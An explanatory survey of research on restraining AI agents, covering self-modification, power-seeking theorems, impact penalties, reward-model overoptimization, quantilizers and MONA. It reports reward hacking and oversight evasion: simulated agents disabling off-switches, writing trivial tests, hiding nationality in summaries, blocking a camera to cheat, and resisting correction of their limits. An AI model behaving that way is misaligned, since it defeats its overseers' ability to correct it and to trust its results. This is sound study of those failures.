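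Some limits on AI systems are clearly outside the agent's goal. Designers often make a learning agent try actions that don't look best so that it learns more about its environment. Everitt and colleagues point out that this exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. A quantilizer's cutoff is also outside its utility function. The off-switch robot's deference is inside its goal, because it follows from that goal. Gauthier treated human promise-keeping as something like an inside limit, while Parfit treated it as an outside one.

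A serious drawback of putting the limit inside the goal is that the agent will resist later corrections to it. If the designers set the penalty for breaking a vase at 5 and later decide that it should have been 50, the robot will resist the change for the same reason that it resisted deleting the penalty. An agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns may likewise modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The chess player won't change its own utility function, but it might still tamper with the program that reports whether it has won.

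### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assumed an agent that always takes the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studied agents that fall slightly short of this, and found that the ability to self-modify can be very harmful in such agents.

Suppose an agent's choices are always within ε of the best possible value, and it multiplies the value of future rewards by γ for each step of delay. A loss that occurs far in the future looks small from today, so a modification that will eventually be disastrous can still fall within today's margin of error. The loss at step t, measured at that step, can be as large as

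ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the most that the agent could lose, which is 1/(1 − γ) if rewards range from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most it could lose is 10. The possible loss grows from 0.01 at the start to about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44, and by 66 steps the agent could be losing everything. An agent that was just as error-prone at every step but could not rewrite itself would never be more than 0.01 below the best.

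Other kinds of error don't grow like this. An agent that chooses perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2 in this example, whether or not it can modify itself, because its later versions use the same slightly wrong utility function.

These figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent could do roughly this badly, but not that a typical one would. Their result still gives an imperfect agent an instrumental reason for restraint. If it cares about the distant future and knows that its choices are slightly unreliable, it may do better by binding itself never to modify itself. It is less clear whether such an agent would recognize this reason. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but note that the same errors would affect its reasoning about them.

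### How much convergence predicts

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence tells us much about what AI systems will do. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) found that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep those desires and leave themselves more choices for later, but he found no tendency to acquire resources, and he does not think power-seeking is a convergent goal. David Thorstad (2024) concluded that the formal theorems don't show what they are meant to show and don't strongly support worries about an AI catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that both arguments mainly show a lack of support for the claim that agents will seek power, which is different from evidence that they won't.

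Tarsney's own verdict is mixed. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the wider position. If the wider position extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

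But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so we often can't say which position gives more power. An example adapted from Tarsney's proof has four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others a chance of one sixth.

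| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of making one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one outcome terrible (0) and the rest fine (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one outcome (1) and not the rest (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the first position if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't predict its choice from the claim that agents seek power.

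Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or gaining the power required a very large sacrifice.

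He leaves it to future work to calculate how often a random agent would seek power when the attempt might fail. The fork gives a simple case. Suppose that each outcome's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that the path on the right fails with probability f, which is worth 0. The agent goes right if the best outcome there, multiplied by 1 − f, beats the one on the left. With n outcomes on the right, the chance of this is (1 − f) × n/(n + 1):

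| Chance that the right path fails | Agents that go right, 3 outcomes | Agents that go right, 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 89% |
| 33% | 50% | 66% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |

A one in three risk of failure is enough to cancel the tendency to go right when there are three outcomes, but with 99 outcomes, about half of the agents would still go right at a 50% risk of losing everything. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger for an agent whose rivals can punish it than for one that could soon be beyond their reach.

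### Subgoals and virtues

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that pursuing a subgoal calls for more restraint than pursuing a final goal. Suppose somebody's only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, it doesn't matter to her if the oven melts. But if she first has to buy cocoa, that subgoal carries an implicit constraint not to smash the eggs or melt the oven, because she still needs them for the cake.

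This is an instrumental reason for restraint, and it applies even if the baker doesn't care about eggs for their own sake. It can extend quite far, since an agent that isn't sure what it will need later should avoid damaging things that are useful for many purposes. However, it protects only what the agent expects to need, and only until the cake is finished. It also gives the baker no reason to leave eggs for anyone else. Wentworth and Lorell suggested that an AI system might be built to treat all its goals as subgoals of this kind, but agents don't do this by default.

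Matt MacDermott asked in the same year whether instrumental convergence applies to agents driven by virtues. An agent that wants to bring about an outcome has a reason to gain whatever power would help, but an honest person can be honest today with the power he already has. He may still plan effectively when honesty requires it, for example to find the owner of a lost wallet, but he plans in order to act honestly and stops once he has done so.

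The answer probably depends on how the agent understands the virtue. If it wants to tell as many truths as possible over its lifetime, honesty is an outcome to maximize, and the agent has a reason to survive, gather resources and perhaps even lie once to tell more truths later. Most of these reasons disappear if it wants only to act honestly in each situation. The player in Montezuma's Revenge showed a similar difference between rewards for moves and rewards for later screens. A virtue that is part of what the agent values is also a limit inside the goal, so a realistic agent would have a reason to keep it.

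Tarsney is more cautious about agents that dislike power-seeking itself. He notes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, the agent is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so agents might still tend to seek power on average. This is less worrying if designers can choose an agent's virtues, but then we do know something about its preferences.

### What the theorems leave open

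Most of these results assume that we know nothing about what the agent wants, which may not be true of real agents. An AI system's goals aren't random, because training favours some over others. Turner and Tadepalli caution that an agent trained with a reward doesn't necessarily pursue that reward. If training made the outcome on the left the best one 90% of the time, it would hardly matter that there are three outcomes on the right. Training could also make the agent want something that is available only on the right.

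Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their preferences won't change. That excludes Ulysses, who had the best reason to give up an option. The theorems are about agents who have little to gain from binding themselves, so they can't show that binding is a mistake for other agents.

Finding out why a particular agent respects a limit requires observing it, and a single test may not be enough. The agent may have made the limit part of its goal, may not know how to remove it, or may have found that the drawbacks of removing it outweigh the benefits. If the limit is part of its goal, the agent should keep it even as it becomes more capable and as breaking the limit becomes more beneficial. If the agent was merely unable to remove the limit, greater ability should be enough to end its restraint. If the drawbacks deterred it, a larger benefit should be enough.

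## Simulated agents with limits on side effects

A robot is rewarded only for reaching the other side of a room, and the fastest route goes through a vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also need penalties for scratching the furniture, spilling paint and countless other side effects. They can instead try to cover all of these at once with an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world. They subtract that score from the agent's reward.

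Researchers first tested impact measures in grid worlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses a point at every step. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out, while a slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent could still push it back. A score hidden from the agent also deducts 10 points for a box in a corner. If the longer route takes two extra steps, an agent on the shortest route earns 2 points more in reward but 8 points less on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms on this and similar problems. Both learned to collect the visible reward well but did badly on the hidden scores, as expected of agents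 with no mechanism for avoiding side effects.

### Baseline, deviation and weight

An impact measure needs a baseline, which is the state of the world that we compare the actual one with. It could be the room as it was when the robot started, or as it would be now if the robot had done nothing. The measure also needs a way of scoring deviation from the baseline, and a weight β that sets how strongly to penalize that deviation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

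task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

Suppose that crossing the room through the vase is worth 1, that going around is worth 0.9 because it takes longer, and that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5. If β is the weight on deviations, the robot goes around when 1 − 0.5β is less than 0.9, so β must be above 0.2. Too high a weight would prevent useful tasks that require some irreversible change, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. If the omelette is worth 1 and the broken eggs also count as 0.5, the robot will cook only if β is below 2. Any weight between 0.2 and 2 therefore protects the vase and allows the omelette, whereas a strict ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but prevent the robot from cooking.

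The simplest way to score deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Once it has broken one vase it can't, so breaking another 99 adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which averages how much less reachable the agent has made each possible state of the world, compared with the baseline.

If the robot can stand in ten places and the room holds two vases, each whole or broken, there are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible states. The robot can reach all 40 while both vases are whole. After breaking one vase it can reach only 20, for a penalty of 0.5, and after breaking both it can reach only 10, for a penalty of 0.75. The second broken vase therefore adds to the penalty, but only half as much as the first. In a room full of vases, breaking the last few would add almost nothing.

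### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by what the agent is able to achieve. Besides its task, the agent has a list of auxiliary goals, which may be random. It loses reward for any action that changes its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing at that step. They called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). Its reward for taking action a in situation s is

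R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

R is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, λ is the weight, and Qᵢ is how much reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i by pursuing only that goal afterwards. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to score the auxiliary goals.

To compute one step, suppose that the robot is next to the vase and has three auxiliary goals:

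| What the robot could earn on each goal | After doing nothing | After breaking the vase | After stepping around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase on its stand | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Reach the window | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Reach the door | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Total change | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The values after doing nothing add up to 20. If we credit each step with the value of the route it begins and use a penalty weight of 0.6, breaking the vase scores 1 − 0.6 × 10/20 = 0.70, stepping around it scores 0.9 − 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.87, and doing nothing scores 0. The robot therefore steps around the vase.

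Random goals can protect a vase for much the same reason that agents with different goals tend to pursue the same means. An action that destroys options usually interferes with many goals at once, possibly including the one the designers meant but failed to write down. Five random goals were enough in the grid world with the box.

The formula also penalizes the robot for gains in ability, such as getting closer to the window. This matters because an agent that is about to be switched off could improve its prospects for almost every goal by disabling the switch, and a formula that counted only losses would not penalize that.

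For an agent that takes its task reward as final, this penalty only hinders its goal. Turner later described a situation where the behaviour the penalty encourages would serve the agent's own ends. A human and an agent play a game in which the agent learns its goal only after it has started to act, so it does best by preparing for a range of plausible goals. Suppose that breaking the vase saves time worth 0.1, but there is a 20% chance that the goal will require the vase and be worth 1. Breaking it would then gain 0.1 but lose 0.2 on average. An agent that maximizes expected reward would leave the vase alone without any penalty, much as the uncertain robot left its off-switch alone.

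### Loopholes in the definition

An agent that maximizes a penalized reward will exploit errors in the penalty just as it would exploit errors in the task reward. Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five grid worlds to expose such errors. In each, the agent could do one kind of harm: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody else. They compared several versions of the penalty, which avoided the following harms:

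| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, without looking ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
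| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to block changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. With this baseline, agents with relative reachability or AUP did worse than agents without any penalty, scoring 0 rather than 0.8 on a scale where the desired behaviour scores 1. Comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing fixes the problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

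That baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own good effects. Suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Here too, many of the penalized agents scored 0, compared with 0.98 for agents without a penalty. The proposed fix is the stepwise baseline in the AUP formula, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for the rescue and not again for leaving the vase where it is.

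A stepwise baseline still assumes that doing nothing is harmless. For an agent driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define a default that works for every task.

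Comparing single steps also misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. If each later step counts 0.4% less than the one before, as in Turner and colleagues' tests, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the agent would be switched off if it kept doing nothing. Comparing what happens when the agent does nothing for several more steps after each option fixes this. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead, which was enough for the agent to leave the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare all later steps, giving more weight to the nearer ones.

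Acting through a second agent is harder to prevent. The AUP formula measures only what the agent could do. A factory robot that took over the building would receive a large penalty, because its ability to achieve many goals would change. But it could switch on another robot that has the same task and takes no orders from the first. The new robot could take over the building without changing what the first could do, and the penalty would be close to zero. Designers could count a helper's abilities as the agent's own, but the agent would then have a reason to build a helper that the formula didn't cover. The five grid worlds don't test this, because they contain nothing the agent could use as a helper.

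If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing. The robot in the worked example would stand still at any weight above 18. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the game, so the agent loses all ability to pursue its auxiliary goals and receives a penalty equal to the full weight λ. Its net reward for arriving is 1 − λ, and no agent with a weight above 1 went to the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, so that any mistakes make the agent too cautious.

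### Whether restraint cost reward

In four of the five grid worlds, the full version of AUP earned the task reward and did no harm, with at most a short delay. In the off-switch world, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so it earned no reward because of its restraint.

SafeLife is a much larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each turn depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, and then leaves through an exit. The grid also contains fragile green patterns. They do not affect the reward, but a separate score measures how much their final layout differs from what it would have been without the agent.

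Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They tested each agent on 100 levels without moving patterns, and played each level ten times:

| Task | Weight | Share of possible points | Damage to green patterns (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| Building | 1 | 42% | 0.21 |
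| Building | 2 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Removing | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| Removing | 1 | 70% | 0.19 |
| Removing | 2 | 53% | 0.10 |

Here restraint reduced both the damage and the reward. The penalty backfired where the world kept changing by itself, as on levels with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. On the removal task, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance to these yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to restore the starting layout. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 7% without protecting the green patterns any better.

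AUP did better on the same kind of problem. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from images that the agent saw while moving at random. They compared the resulting agents with ones that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
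|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Removing | About equal | About 75% |

Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty, though subtracted from the reward, helped the agents earn more of it by steering them toward better behaviour while they were still learning. In support of this, the agents learned faster once the penalty was switched on than the unpenalized ones had. A penalty could not raise the reward of a perfect maximizer, which could have behaved in exactly the same way without it.

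The gains are not very reliable, however. On the easier building task, another unpenalized algorithm learned more slowly but eventually collected more reward than AUP. In a further series of runs on that task, AUP with its usual settings earned 98% of the unpenalized reward and caused just over half as many side effects. It seems that a well-designed penalty often lowers a learning agent's reward only slightly or not at all, and occasionally raises it. Agents with the crude penalty for any change earned less reward than AUP agents throughout. AUP agents also became more cautious as the penalty's weight increased, until they stopped moving altogether.

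### A weight that adjusts itself

In these experiments the designers chose a weight, or a schedule for raising it during training, in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is acting. Someone sets a target α for how often harm may occur, and after each step the weight changes according to

new weight = old weight + η × (harm − α)

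where harm is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful step raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one step in ten does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that if doing nothing is always harmless and every other action carries some penalty, the rate of harm can't stay above the target in the long run, whatever situations arise. The guarantee is weak over short runs. If a weight of 1 were enough to stop the agent completely, and the weight started at 0 with η = 0.1, the rate could exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points over 100 steps, and by up to about 1 point over 1,000.

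An experiment compared this method with fixed-weight AUP in a grid world where an agent crosses a landscape inhabited by eight species and does harm whenever it enters an occupied square. The species are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both agents did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. In a 70-step winter run, the fixed-weight agent once waited 33 steps in a row, although there was little to avoid.

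The adjusting agent did more harm in total than the fixed agent, 116 units compared with 107 over one summer run and one winter run, because the rule controls how often harm occurs but not how much. The method also loses part of the appeal of AUP, whose random goals were meant to protect things nobody had thought to list. This rule works only if somebody can recognize harm and report it soon after each step. Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

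They also applied the method to text adventure games, where a language model chose the moves and the penalty came from five weaker models that judged matters such as honesty and fairness. The penalty was meant to limit avoidable wrongdoing, such as theft or betrayal.

| Game | Target | Rate of violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | No penalty | 21.5% | 54 |
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
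| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | No penalty | 30% | 435 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 15% | 12% | 343 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 5% | 6.1% | 316 |

Mild restraint reduced the reward by a fifth in one game and not at all in the other. The difference presumably depends on how often a game's designer rewards wrongdoing.

### From toy worlds to larger ones

Leike and colleagues regard grid worlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a small board is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated. On that view, the failures are the most reliable results. If an agent takes away a customer's sushi, researchers don't need a larger experiment to confirm that its penalty is wrong.

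The successes are weaker evidence because the designers knew which harm to look for in each world. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues also picked the weight that did best on the hidden score, which would not be available for a real robot. The main AUP trials on SafeLife tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When Turner and colleagues trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below those of unpenalized agents.

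Exact relative reachability is also hard to scale because it compares every pair of states. The room with two vases has 1,600 pairs, but a SafeLife level has billions of states. AUP avoids this comparison by learning only a few auxiliary goals, but it has to estimate how well the agent could achieve them, and errors in those estimates make the penalty less accurate.

None of these agents could edit its own reward, so the experiments don't test the argument that capable agents remove their limits. Turner concluded in 2022 that AUP reduces an agent's impact but does not reliably stop it from seeking power.

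## Experiments that limit how hard an AI system optimizes

An impact measure limits what an agent changes in the world. Designers can also limit how hard the agent pursues its proxy goal, for example by ending its training early. To test whether this helps, researchers again need a second score that is closer to what they want and is not used in the optimization.

Many of these experiments use language models. Developers often train a language model further with a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of answers to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

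### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges because buying enough human judgements was too expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score its answers.

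The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means harder optimization. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from its starting point by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) × log[P(y) / P₀(y)], summed over all answers y

Here P₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and P(y) is the probability after optimization. The KL divergence is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed, and grows as the system favors answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

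If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly further optimization counteracts this. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), so the gold score peaks there. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

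| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises with every row of such a table, so someone who watched only the proxy would not know when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as this pattern, in which, past some threshold, the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

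Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000. They found the same rise and fall with reinforcement learning, where the curve is d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

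In these experiments, optimizing against a better proxy required less restraint. β fell as the proxy models grew, and training them on more comparisons also reduced the damage. Using a larger language model made little difference to the restraint needed. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that the right amount of restraint depends more on the quality of the measure than on the ability of the agent.

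Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimize against a proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Their theory implies that the KL divergence should grow like log M. For best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing among about ten times as many answers. The limit on optimization should therefore loosen as the proxy improves, but it doesn't disappear.

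### Stopping early and staying close

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which penalizes the system for moving away from its starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as ending the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, systems with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. The penalty could still help by stopping a system near its peak gold score, but it didn't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

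Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically why stopping early can work. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the argument, the proxy reward and the true reward diverge when optimization pushes the system against a limit on what it can do. Suppose a robot can work up to ten hours a day in a shop, stacking shelves or helping customers. The proxy gives 3 points for an hour of stacking and 2 for an hour of helping, but the owner values them at 1 and 2. Training starts with an idle robot and increases both activities in a 3 to 2 ratio, because the proxy rises fastest in that direction.

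| Stage of training | Hours stacking | Hours helping | Proxy score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The day is full | 6 | 4 | 26 | 14 |
| Training ends | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Until the day is full, more work improves both measures. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot replaces helping with stacking, so the owner should stop the training there. She would still get less than the 20 she could get from ten hours of helping. To know when to stop, she also needs some idea of how far the proxy differs from what she wants.

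### Quantilizers in practice

A quantilizer, which picks from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, should also avoid the extremes where a proxy fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* first tested this in a grid world with up to four good squares worth 0.9 and one bad square that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. An ordinary learning agent got a high displayed reward but a low true one. The quantilizing agent got a similar displayed reward and a much higher true one, though its results varied more. An agent that settles at random on one of the five squares would produce this pattern, since it would get 0.9 four times in five and otherwise nothing.

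Carey tested quantilizers on harder tasks. In each of three games he gave the agent a misleading reward and scored it by something else:

- In Mountain Car, the reward was for being far to the right. The optimizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finishing line.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward. The optimizing agent leaned until it fell over.
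- In Video Pinball, the reward was the score in the game. The optimizing agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely, and Carey deducted points for that.

The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded games played by people, and imitated only the highest-scoring ones. They did better than the optimizing agents in all three games. But in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than an agent that imitated all the recordings and ignored the reward. A quantilizer clearly beat that agent only in Hopper, and that quantilizer used just the top 1% of recordings. Carey's results are therefore good evidence against fully optimizing a bad proxy, but weak evidence that partly optimizing it is better than not optimizing it at all.

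Pinball was also the only one of the three games to which the quantilizer theorem applied, so the theorem was a poor guide to where the method would work. This was probably because the agents had to learn their distributions from limited recordings.

### Discounting unfamiliar answers

A system can also search widely but distrust high scores for unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built such a method for best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network on typical answers to predict how the reward model would represent an answer internally. The network predicts well for answers like those it has seen and badly for strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. The system picks the answer with the highest

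reward score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the degree of caution. Researchers call this approach pessimistic, because it assumes that an uncertain score is probably too high. It resembles Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which also marks down the estimates that are likely to be furthest off.

Yu and colleagues tested it on three sets of reasoning problems, where the true score is the share of correct answers. They trained the extra network only on the easiest set, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

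| Problems | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

At 512 answers, caution improved accuracy on every set. On GSM8K, however, a designer could get 7.8 of the 9.6 points gained just by choosing among fewer answers. On the two harder sets, the reward model with the right n did better than the combined method at 512. The advantage of caution is that it avoids the search for the right n, which requires a set of problems with known solutions.

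On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This may reflect the reward model's weakness more than the value of restraint. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, since familiar answers tend to follow the required format. In one case, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

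Other methods keep the selected answers statistically close to those of the starting model. Yu and colleagues consider one of these, proposed by Audrey Huang and colleagues in 2025, too conservative. Its results kept improving as n grew, but they seldom beat ordinary best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) also criticize earlier alternatives to best-of-n. They judge methods by how often one answer beats another in a direct comparison, and prove that these alternatives fall short by that standard. They also propose a variant and prove that it eliminates reward hacking without worsening statistical performance.

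### Short horizons with approval

Best-of-n sampling chooses among finished answers, but an agent that acts in several steps can use early steps to prepare a later hack. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which shortens the agent's horizon. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the reward that follows it, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds sensible.

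In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial test cases that almost any program would pass. Under MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality test cases.

In another test the model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. By design, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. Ordinary training produced summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone, so an English applicant got a more sceptical summary than a Welsh applicant with the same finances. The model trained with MONA scored lower, about as well as it could without using nationality.

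The last test used a grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera's view can push in a second box. If this takes 15 extra steps, it gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. An agent with a one-step horizon sees only the 0.01 that the first of those steps costs, and the overseer's approval favours the honest route. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the rates for ordinary training and MONA from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and added a small trial of his own:

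| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

For the learned version, Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a network trained on examples. The agent didn't cheat, but that is not much of an achievement because it also rarely finished the task. The low completion rate may reflect too little training, since Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

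The method also depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a separate copy of the model would finish the loan task, the agent learned to signal nationality to that copy. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that just looks up the expected outputs.

### Small distances and large errors

Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that staying close to a trusted policy may not help if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and a flaw in the proxy scores it at 1,000. Raising the answer's probability to 1% adds 10 to the average proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence produced by sampling two answers and choosing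 the better one. A KL penalty would hardly discourage this change unless it were strong enough to prevent nearly all useful learning.

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, a one-in-a-million error is only about 4.8, and the same change would add less than 0.05. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they examined looked more like these, but warned that future sources of reward might be worse. Aouad and colleagues assume normally distributed rewards, so their budget rule doesn't settle the matter.

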